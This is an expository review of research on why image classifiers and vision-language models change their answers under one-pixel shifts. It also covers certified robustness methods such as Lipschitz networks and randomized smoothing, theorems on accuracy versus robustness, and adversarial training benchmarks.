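Networks usually give the same answer after a one-pixel shift, even though the shift moves a typical photograph about eleven times as far in pixel space as the attacks on AlexNet did. Exceptions are common, though, which is surprising because engineers designed convolutional networks partly to ignore shifts.

### Why convolution isn't enough

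Because a convolutional layer uses the same weights everywhere, shifting the image by one pixel also shifts the feature map by one position, except at the edges. Many networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average. An average doesn't depend on where the values are, so the shift should not affect the answer.

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) trace this expectation to Kunihiko Fukushima. He wrote that shifting a pattern did not affect the response of the final layer at all in his neocognitron, a 1980s forerunner of convolutional networks.

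The argument fails when layers use a stride greater than one. A layer with a stride of two keeps every other output, so after a one-pixel shift it keeps the values it previously skipped. A two-pixel shift is harmless because the layer keeps the same values, moved over by one place. Strides multiply from layer to layer, so after five layers with a stride of two, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are sure to be harmless. Azulay and Weiss give the combined stride of InceptionResNetV2, a large photograph classifier, as 60, which means that only one in 3,600 combinations of horizontal and vertical shifts is sure to be harmless.

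The obvious fix is to remove the strides. Azulay and Weiss removed them from a small CIFAR-10 network, which then gave the same answer wherever the picture was and stayed about as accurate (roughly 80%). But every layer then has to process a full-sized map, which takes too much computation for large pictures.

According to signal processing theory, sampling a feature map with a stride of s does no harm if the map contains no wave that repeats more often than once every 2s positions. The kept values then determine all the skipped ones, and their average equals the average of the whole map. Sampling makes any finer waves look like coarser ones. This effect, called aliasing, also explains why wheels in films sometimes seem to turn backwards.

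### Seven numbers

The textbook way to meet the condition is to blur before sampling. Azulay and Weiss use two lists of seven numbers to show why this may not be enough in a neural network. Each list contains a single spike, and the spikes are one place apart.

| Step | First list | Sum of first | Second list | Sum of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
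| Blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 16 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 |
| Keep every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 |
| Set values below 5 to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6 |

Without the blur, sampling would have missed the spike in the first list and kept the one in the second. At a stride of two, only the finest wave, which alternates up and down, can make the two sums differ, and the blur's weights cancel it exactly because 1 − 4 + 6 − 4 + 1 = 0.

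The sums agree after sampling, but the values behind them don't. One list has two 4s and the other has a 6, and only the 6 passes the threshold. If the threshold had come before the sampling, each list would have kept its single 6. (A standard ReLU would subtract 5 from every value first, giving final sums of 0 and 1, which still differ.)

Blurring alone can't guarantee invariance to shifts, because the sampling condition has to hold for everything the later layers compute. Each nonlinear step can create new high frequencies, and whether it does depends on the weights the network has learned.

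### The same small shift for every picture

To find out how often this matters, Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and six trained networks. The work first appeared in 2018 and in its final form in 2019. They made one-pixel changes in four ways:

- They cropped a square from the photograph, moved the crop by one pixel diagonally and resized both versions for the network.
- They shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.
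- They did the same but filled the background with colours from nearby parts of the photograph.
- They left the shrunken photograph where it was and enlarged it by one pixel.

These are the shares of photographs for which the top answer changed. The ranges cover copies of the same network from two software libraries.

| Network | Ordinary crop | Shrunken, on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 5–6% | 11–18% |
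| ResNet50 | 6–14% | 20–29% |
| DenseNet121 | 7% | 19% |

The highest rates, close to 30%, therefore apply to small pictures in a large frame. For ordinary crops, the rate was much lower.

Azulay and Weiss applied one small shift to each picture, without searching for one that would fool the network, and counted how often the network's answer changed. So these are failure rates for ordinary movement.

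Azulay and Weiss think that networks learn to ignore shifts only in pictures like the ones they trained on. This would explain why networks remain sensitive to shifts even though they usually train on random crops of each photograph, which show the same object in many positions. ImageNet photographs tend to frame their subjects in similar ways. For instance, nearly all the Tibetan terriers appear in close-up with their faces in the middle.

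One experiment measured how typical each test picture was by its similarity to its ten nearest training pictures, using a network's internal features. All the pictures were ordinary crops. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical pictures, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. The size of the embedded picture had a similar effect. Roughly 10% of answers changed at about 220 pixels, close to the size most of the networks expected, compared with about 30% at 100 pixels in the newer networks.

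### Searching for the worst movement

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) searched for rotations and shifts that made networks misclassify pictures. They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. A person would notice many of these movements but would still recognize the object. The researchers tried 775 combinations of shift and angle on each picture and counted the network as correct only if it classified every version correctly.

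| Network | Unmoved | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99% | 90% | 71% | 26% |
| MNIST, L∞ adversarial training | 99% | 34% | 72% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 93% | 66% | 25% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ adversarial training | 80% | 59% | 21% | 6% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76% | 60% | 45% | 31% |

Adversarial training with an L∞ budget did not meaningfully protect networks against shifts. On CIFAR-10, about the same fraction of correct answers survived the worst shift as with ordinary training. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network was far less robust to shifts than the ordinary one. This makes sense geometrically, because shifting a sharp-edged picture moves it well outside the small L∞ ball in which the network is trained to give a constant answer.

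Gradient-based search, the usual way to find attacks, works well on pixel values but poorly on shifts and rotations. It reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 63%, while trying ten random movements reduced it to 20%. The loss rises and falls many times as a picture turns and slides, so a search that only moves uphill gets stuck at a low peak. Trying a grid of values is practical with only three numbers to choose (two for the shift and one for the angle), but would be hopeless with 150,528 pixel values.

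Training on randomly moved pictures raised accuracy under the worst combination of movements from 3% to 59% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31% to 33% on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues then tried ten random movements of each training picture and trained on the one with the highest loss, which raised accuracy to 69% on CIFAR-10 and 53% on ImageNet. Adding a vote over several random movements of the test picture brought the best results to 82% and 56%, still well below the accuracy on unmoved pictures.

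### Blurring inside the network

Random movements in training leave the strides as they are. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, changed the layers themselves. Many networks shrink their feature maps by max-pooling, which divides the map into small windows and keeps the largest value in each. For windows of two, the list

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. Shift the list by one place and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1.

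Zhang split max-pooling into two steps, first taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every second result, and added a blur between the steps. With the blur, the two outputs in the example become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer to each other. The same method works for strided convolutions.

Zhang compared each network's answers for two randomly shifted crops of the same ImageNet picture. With the strongest blur tested, the share of matching answers rose from 89.2% to 91.3% for ResNet50 and from 78.2% to 82.5% for AlexNet. ResNet50's accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%. Zhang had not expected this, because blurring removes information.

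The gain in consistency was modest. One reason may be that Zhang left ResNet50's first stride unchanged to save computation, and another is the threshold problem from the seven-number example. Azulay and Weiss found that in networks with this kind of blur, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of answers for small embedded pictures.

Zhang also let a CIFAR-10 network adjust the blur during training. Accuracy held steady, but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% with the wider filter. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training pictures, and a network can apparently produce those answers without making its layers insensitive to shifts.

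### Choosing which values to keep

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) presents a way to avoid the threshold problem. A layer with a stride of two can keep either the values in the odd places of a list or those in the even places. Shifting the list by one place swaps these two sets without changing their values. The layer can therefore keep whichever set has the larger norm, instead of always keeping the odd places.

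This works on the seven-number example. After the blur, the first list has 0, 4, 4, 0 in its odd places and 1, 6, 1 in its even places. The squares add up to 32 for the odd places and 38 for the even places, so the layer keeps 1, 6, 1. The second list has 1, 6, 1, 0 in its odd places and 4, 4, 0 in its even places, so the layer again keeps the set with the 6. The threshold now gives a sum of 6 both times.

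For images, a stride of two leaves four possible sets, and the method works the same way. Except in rare cases where the norms tie, a network built this way gives exactly the same answer after any cyclic shift by whole pixels, even before training. On ImageNet, the method raised the consistency of a ResNet-18 trained without shifted images from 80.4% to 100%, and its accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%.

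This kind of invariance also holds for unfamiliar pictures, unlike invariance learned from examples. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test pictures upside down, a network trained on shifted pictures gave consistent answers only 85% of the time, while their network remained at 100%. However, their network classified only 45% of the upside-down pictures correctly, which shows that an invariant network can give the same wrong answer in every position.

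The guarantee also holds only for cyclic shifts. A crop shift brings in new pixels at the edge, and their influence spreads inwards from layer to layer. In CIFAR-10 tests with crop shifts, the method raised ResNet-18's consistency from 90.8% to 95.1%, about as much as a strong blur did.

### Does more training data solve it?

If networks keep the same answer after a shift only for pictures similar to their training data, a much larger training set might extend this to almost every picture. Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested this in *Lost in Translation* with OpenCLIP, which was trained on two billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2, another large network, which was trained without labels. They shifted the crop of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, chosen so that the main object stayed fully in view.

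They asked whether an adversary could change the output by moving the crop one pixel in any direction, including diagonally. They measured the output by the predicted class and by the closest match, meaning the picture with the most similar features among 1,300 others of the same class.

| Network | Closest match changes | Predicted class changes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 54% | 14% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 34% | 6% |
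| OpenCLIP | 43% | 15% |
| DINOv2 | 38% | 7% |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 10% | 3% |

The closest match changes far more often than the class because all 1,300 candidates show the same kind of thing, and several may be almost equally similar to the photograph. If the best candidate has a similarity of 0.801 and the next 0.800, a tiny change in the features can swap them. Changing the class usually takes a larger change, enough to cross a decision boundary. The 38% for DINOv2 therefore shows that its features change when the image moves, but not that they change a lot. A different match could still matter in an image search, where the user sees it.

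The adversary also makes both figures higher than they would be in ordinary use. With a random one-pixel shift, DINOv2's closest match changed for 15% of photographs and its predicted class for only 2.4%. (OpenCLIP's class figures are not quite comparable, because its class came from a vote among similar pictures instead of a trained classifier.)

More training data didn't obviously help. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, did slightly better than DINOv2 on both measures. The alias-free network, designed to be invariant to cyclic shifts, did best without further treatment, but an adversary could still change its closest match for one photograph in ten by shifting the crop one pixel.

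### Looking at the same crop each time

Shifman and Weiss also proposed a remedy that needs no retraining. A program scores every smaller crop of a picture and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. Two views of a scene one pixel apart share most of their crops. If the same crop scores highest in both, the network receives identical input and must give the same answer.

The only requirement is that the score depends on no pixels outside the crop, so it doesn't have to detect the object. A fixed random pattern of weights works nearly as well as a blob-detecting filter.

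How often can an adversary still succeed? Suppose the picture is n pixels wide, the crops are k pixels wide and the adversary can shift the view by up to Δ pixels in each direction. A crop can then take a = n − k + 1 positions along each side. All the possible views together contain (a + 2Δ)² different crops, and (a − 2Δ)² of these appear in every view. If the highest-scoring crop is one of the shared ones, it wins every time. Assuming that the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, the adversary's chance of success is at most

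1 − ((a − 2Δ) / (a + 2Δ))².

For 224-pixel images and 140-pixel crops, a is 85, and the bound for a one-pixel shift is 9%. With the method, DINOv2's closest match changed 5% of the time, down from 38%, and its predicted class changed about 1% of the time, down from 7%. Both rates are below the bound because a different crop often gives the same answer. The method also lowered accuracy from 84.1% to about 82.5%.

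The guarantee weakens quickly as the shift grows. The bound is 58% for a nine-pixel shift, and there is no guarantee for shifts of 43 pixels or more, because no crop appears in every view. Smaller crops would improve the bound but show the network less of the picture. The proof also covers only whole-pixel shifts, but turning a real camera can shift the image by a fraction of a pixel.

### Transformers and the patch grid

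Many recent image models are vision transformers. They cut the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and mix information between tokens in a step called attention. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, point out that cutting a picture into patches is the same as a convolution with a stride equal to the patch width. A one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch, with no blur to reduce the effect.

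The modified version replaces this one large stride with several small ones and filters out fine waves before each. It applies nonlinear functions on a finer grid and filters the result before returning to the coarser one, which largely avoids the problem in the seven-number example. Its attention compares features with one another, whereas standard attention compares patches. It does this by multiplying features together and summing over all positions, and this sum stays the same when everything shifts.

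The table shows ImageNet results for three versions of one small transformer under cyclic shifts. The last column is the accuracy when an adversary can choose any whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels in each direction.

| Version | Accuracy | Same answer, whole-pixel shift | Same answer, half-pixel shift | Accuracy, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% |
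| With Chaman and Dokmanić's sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 81.3% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% |

Adaptive sampling makes a network perfectly consistent under whole-pixel shifts but much less consistent under half-pixel shifts, because a half-pixel shift creates new values instead of rearranging the old ones. The alias-free version handles both kinds of shift almost equally well. It was more accurate under crop shifts than the five other transformers in the comparison, but it has no guarantee for these shifts. It took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the original, mainly because the filtering is slow on current hardware.

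Work from 2026 still finds effects of the patch grid. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) tests how well a simple program can read the cells of a coloured grid from a transformer's features. Cells inside a patch are easier to recover than cells that cross a patch boundary, so a small change in the coloured grid's size can change the accuracy considerably. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) leaves the network unchanged, runs it once for each of several patch-grid positions and averages the aligned outputs.

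### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models take a picture and a written question and reply in words. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, answers that a picture contains two monarch butterflies. A cyclic shift of two pixels to the left changes its answer to "no".

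They tested several models on questions with a small set of possible answers, shifting each picture sideways by up to 16 pixels:

| Model | Shifts that changed the answer | Pictures with at least one change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |

The rates in the last column are higher because each picture had several chances to produce a change. The rate also depends on the type of question. In another collection, shifts changed at least one of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers for 31% of pictures with counting questions, but only 14% of pictures with questions about the whole scene.

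Rosenfeld and colleagues turned off random sampling, so a model should give the same reply to the same input. Commercial models can still vary a little between identical requests, which might account for some of the changes in GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers. This variation is less likely to explain the similar rate for Qwen, which researchers can run on their own machines.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash appear to be the newest leading commercial models with published results from a test like this. Both were several generations old by late 2026, so the rates for current models could be quite different.

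A model's overall accuracy can stay steady even when individual answers change, because a shift may correct one answer and spoil another. *SmoothShift* (2026) reports that the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, stays fairly stable when ordinary pictures shift. When an attacker has altered the pictures, most shifts that are not multiples of the model's 14-pixel patch width make the attack much weaker, while shifts of 14 or 28 pixels have far less effect. The attacker's faint pattern seems to depend on its position within each patch, so moving the picture by three pixels can restore the correct answer. An attacker who expected this defence might design a pattern that works in several positions.

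## Can a classifier be both accurate and smooth?

Faint pixel changes can fool classifiers trained in the ordinary way. The cause could be a flaw in the training or a limit that applies to every classifier. Researchers have proved theorems that support each explanation, and these theorems differ mainly in their assumptions about images.

### The gap between classes

Suppose any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove that some classifier is correct on every image and keeps its answer under any change smaller than r. This classifier measures the distance from its input to the nearest image of each class and picks the class with the smallest distance. A cat image is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from the dogs. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from the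 cats and more than r from the dogs, so the answer is still "cat". Each distance changes by no more than the input moves, so it has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

Yang and colleagues then measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one of another class. In the table, r is half the smallest of these distances.

| Collection | Smallest distance between classes | r | Usual budget |
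|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.11 | 0.031 (8/255) |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

These figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy pictures in the last two collections. Every r exceeds the budget, even the larger budgets that other researchers use for MNIST (0.3) and ImageNet (4/255, or 0.016). Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on these collections.

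The measurements cover only the images in each dataset, and other possible images may lie closer together. Some do for MNIST, where Tramèr and colleagues turned some digits into others with changes of 0.3, less than the r of 0.37. The argument is safer for colour photographs, where the allowed changes are much smaller.

This ideal classifier classifies shifted images correctly, because a shifted picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so its distance from the set of all cat pictures is zero. But computing that distance requires every possible cat picture, and a program has only the ones in its training set. Using only those, the rule becomes ordinary nearest-neighbour matching, and a shifted copy may be closer to a picture of a dog than to its own original.

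### Why training may not find it

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a task in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists, but no program can learn the robust one from the examples available. Each example is a list of numbers. All but the last are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each pattern of these signs. The last number is tiny, and its sign gives the label.

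A linear classifier that reads only the last number is always right, but an attacker can erase that number with a tiny change. A robust classifier would ignore it, round the others to +1 or −1 and apply the rule. To learn the rule, a program would have to see nearly every pattern, because knowing one pattern's label doesn't help predict another's. If each list has 27 numbers, a million examples are too few for any learning method to succeed. The first 26 numbers can form about 67 million patterns, so the program has seen at most 1.5% of them and can do little better than guess on the rest. Its average robust accuracy is below 51%.

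Prach and Lampert found a milder version of this problem in real images, which are less arbitrary. More training data reliably improved robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When they kept only the directions in which CIFAR-10 images hardly vary, they could still train an accurate classifier, but not a robust one. These directions are like the last number in the list. A classifier that can't use them has a harder task, which could explain why it needs more examples.

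Their robust networks were flexible enough to fit the training pictures robustly, but they failed on new pictures. Yang and colleagues also found large gaps between training and test accuracy in the methods that produced the most robust networks, and dropout narrowed the gaps for two of these methods.

Ordinary training does make a network somewhat smooth. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) traces this to the first layer, which multiplies pixel values by weights, so the network's sensitivity to those weights limits its sensitivity to the pixels. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to find weights that can change slightly with little effect on the output for the training pictures. Small changes to the pixels of those pictures should then have a limited effect on the output too. In tests on two networks, the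 two sensitivities rose and fell together. The limit isn't tight enough to prevent attacks, since Szegedy and colleagues could fool their networks on every training digit.

### Guarantees from a Lipschitz constant

If the map from pixels to class scores has a Lipschitz constant L under the L2 norm, the answer can't change within a radius of

(gap between the top two scores) / (√2 L).

Luo and colleagues state a version of this rule for every p-norm. The √2 covers the worst case, in which the top score falls and a competing score rises by the same amount. The rule gave AlexNet a radius of only about 0.000009. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't enlarge the radius, because L grows by the same factor as the gap.

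A network's certified accuracy is the share of test pictures it classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the budget. *LiST* (2026) explains that the true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The guarantee may be too conservative to cover some robust pictures, and an attack may miss some adversarial examples.

To get a useful radius, designers can build the network from layers that each have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so that the product is 1 for any number of layers. With L = 1, a gap of 0.2 guarantees an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, the smallest budget in common use for these networks.

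Limiting every layer can also make a network too weak. When Rosca and colleagues trained a small network this way, its accuracy fell sharply, while penalizing steep slopes near the training data did much less harm. But the limit doesn't rule out accuracy in principle, because the scores of Yang and colleagues' ideal classifier have a Lipschitz constant of 1 everywhere.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids some of this weakness by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its L2 length. Because orthogonal layers preserve length in every direction, the multiplied bound does not become loose. For the nonlinear steps, the network replaces some numbers with their absolute values, which never increases the distance between two inputs.

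The network must also combine information from different positions, which convolution normally does. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single feature map, with a stride of one and edges that wrap around, preserves all L2 distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a cyclic shift, possibly with the signs reversed. A blur doesn't preserve all distances because it weakens fine detail. Their network therefore shifts some of its feature maps by one position and leaves the others in place.

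The network adds a learned set of numbers to mark each position, so its design doesn't guarantee the same answer when an object moves.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomized smoothing can turn any classifier into one whose answer is guaranteed not to change within some radius of a picture. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The vote shares change gradually as the picture changes, because nearby pictures produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies. If the noise has standard deviation σ, no class's share can change by more than about 0.4/σ per unit of L2 distance, however steep the original classifier is.

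Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, give the standard formula for the radius:

radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the top two classes and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, a vote of 90% to 10% gives a radius of 0.64, and a vote of 99% to 1% gives 1.16.

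A program can only estimate the shares. Hedayatnia and colleagues use 10,000 noisy copies per picture and accept a 0.1% chance that a guarantee is wrong. Running the classifier on that many copies is slow, whereas a Lipschitz network runs only once per picture and its guarantee is deterministic.

Classifiers often misclassify noisy pictures, so many recent systems first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The cleaning introduces its own errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues searched for the errors that disrupted the classifier most and trained it on them. On ImageNet, this gave a certified accuracy of 64% at a radius of 1, compared with 59% for training on random errors.

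The table shows recent results for both approaches. The Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10 also trained on artificial pictures.

| Method and pictures | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy (L2 radius) |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network, CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% (0.14), 68.6% (0.28), 55.8% (0.42) |
| Smoothing, CIFAR-10 | 75.2% | 62.8% (0.5), 46.6% (1) |
| Lipschitz network, ImageNet, trained for a small radius | 57.0% | 41.2% (0.14) |
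| Lipschitz network, ImageNet, trained for a larger radius | 41.0% | 22.4% (1) |
| Smoothing, ImageNet, weaker noise | 79% | 74% (0.5), 64% (1) |
| Smoothing, ImageNet, stronger noise | 68% | 40% (2), 29% (3) |

The ImageNet results for smoothing come from only 100 images, so they could be off by about ten percentage points. Even so, smoothing is far ahead at a radius of 1.

### Do the guarantees reach a one-pixel shift?

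The radii in the table are too small to cover a one-pixel shift, except for very plain pictures. The largest radius is 3, and a one-pixel shift moves a typical 224 × 224 photograph about 28 units. By the distance formula, the shifted copy would be within 3 units only if neighbouring pixels had a correlation above 0.9994, compared with about 0.95 in ordinary photographs. A one-pixel shift moves a 32 × 32 picture with the same contrast and a correlation of 0.95 about 4 units, which is also well beyond the radii for CIFAR-10.

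Stronger noise would extend the radius, but not far enough. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on that label's true share is only about 99.93%, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. Reaching 28 units would take noise with a standard deviation almost nine times the range from black to white. A guarantee that wide would also be undesirable, because a ball of that size can contain a picture of a different object. Guarantees against shifts have to come from methods that deal with position directly, such as adaptive sampling or choosing the same crop each time.

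The radii don't cover the usual L∞ budgets either. Changing every value by 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image 1.7 units in L2 distance, and changing every value by 4/255 moves a 224 × 224 image 6.1 units.

### Does high dimension make errors inevitable?

Several theorems suggest that wide robustness guarantees are impossible. They rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. In a high-dimensional sphere or cube, for example, a set that fills at least half of the space is close to nearly every point outside it.

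*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) traces this argument to Gilmer and colleagues, who studied data spread over two concentric spheres. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, a random point typically lies only about 0.018 from the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. If a classifier misclassifies 1% of the sphere, the errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a single cap around a pole. A cap of that size begins only 0.042 from the equator, so a typical point is about 0.04 from an error, compared with about 1.4 between two random points.

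A classifier with no errors escapes this argument, and one exists for the two spheres, since it only has to measure the distance from the centre. Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument to perfect classifiers. They assume that the images of a class are spread over the pixel cube with a density of at most U, where U = 1 means evenly over the whole cube. If the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class, a random image of the class is either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of a different answer, with probability at least

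1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.3%. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 picture, a distance of 1 changes each value by less than one brightness step.

The result depends heavily on U. If a class is spread evenly over only 1/145 of the cube, then U is 145 and the bound at ε = 1 drops to zero. Photographs of cats fill a much smaller part of the cube. Pal and colleagues, whose reply Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also describe, prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. If the regions of different classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist.

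Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real classes are this concentrated. For each class, they found the smallest box that contains all its pictures and has sides along the directions in which the pictures vary. They wrote the box's volume as e^(−λD). For 30 kinds of food, λ averaged 0.82 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.27 at 96 × 96. With the 32 × 32 average, Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no information about changes smaller than about 28 units, which is half the distance from the all-black picture to the all-white one.

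The estimate for larger pictures is less reliable. The researchers had only 500 pictures of each food, so they made at least 30,000 by flipping, rotating and otherwise altering them. That is barely more than the 27,648 dimensions of a 96 × 96 picture, so the box probably came out too thin. But even the value at 32 × 32 makes the bound useless for small changes.

A network can fit n training examples with roughly n adjustable weights, but Bubeck and Sellke proved that it needs about n × D to fit them smoothly. Their theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the data are spread out in much the same sense as in the other theorems. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, n × D is about 154 million. If images vary in far fewer than D directions, the requirement should be smaller.

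The Lipschitz networks of Hu and colleagues are about this size. Without artificial training images, increasing the number of weights from 64 million to 256 million raised accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 81.5% to 85.0%, but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to the small training set, which fits Prach and Lampert's finding that robust learning needs more data.

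### The same pictures with more pixels

Even if the theorems don't apply to photographs, extra pixels could make networks easier to fool. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by shrinking the same high-resolution pictures to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, and training separate networks for each size. The tasks included naming foods and identifying which of ten AI image generators had made a picture. They tried four network designs with four kinds of training or defence, and measured the smallest change that fooled a network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

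These are the results for the most robust network at each size, converted into brightness steps and L2 distance:

| Task and picture size | Typical change per value | L2 size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Foods, 64 × 64 | 4.5 steps | 2.0 |
| Foods, 400 × 400 | 1.9 steps | 5.2 |
| Image generators, 64 × 64 | 2.2 steps | 0.9 |
| Image generators, 400 × 400 | 0.45 steps | 1.2 |

The larger pictures are easier to attack by some measures and harder by others. Each value changes less, so the change should be harder to see, but the L2 distance to the boundary is larger. Distances between unrelated pictures grow even more, by a factor of about six, so the boundary is closer relative to those distances.

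Tanay and Griffin enlarged handwritten digits and found that the change needed per pixel stayed the same. Enlarging a small digit adds no detail, whereas a larger photograph contains fine patterns missing from the small version. A network may learn to rely on those patterns, which are easy to alter. This would fit the larger effect for the image generators, since telling generators apart probably depends on faint traces. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not determine how much of the effect comes from geometry and how much from the way networks work.

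### Where adversarial training stands

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, but it gives the best measured results against perturbations within the usual L∞ budgets. The main benchmark is RobustBench, which tests networks with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench networks with ordinary ones in July 2026.

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the comparison, from 2024, correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.28% of pictures attacked with a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, the same method set a record in 2024 with 59.64% accuracy under attack with a budget of 4/255.

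These networks lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures. The record CIFAR-10 network is 5.9 percentage points below the best ordinary one, which scores 99.5%. That comparison mixes the effect of adversarial training with differences in design, so Bunzel also compared each network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design:

| Pictures and budget | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average accuracy, attacked | Difference from a similar ordinary network, unaltered |
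|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

The loss of accuracy is greatest on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and only a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. We would expect this if robust networks must give up easy but fragile patterns and learn harder ones from limited data. Among the CIFAR-10 networks tested with the L∞ budget, a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one came closest to the accuracy of the best ordinary network, falling 4.3 points short.

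Salvatore and colleagues judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision. Experiments by Sharif and colleagues allow a rough comparison. On CIFAR-10 pictures altered to fool a classifier, people lost 12 points of accuracy at about three times the usual perturbation budget, while the record network loses 18 points at the usual budget. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the network faced changes designed to fool it and people did not.
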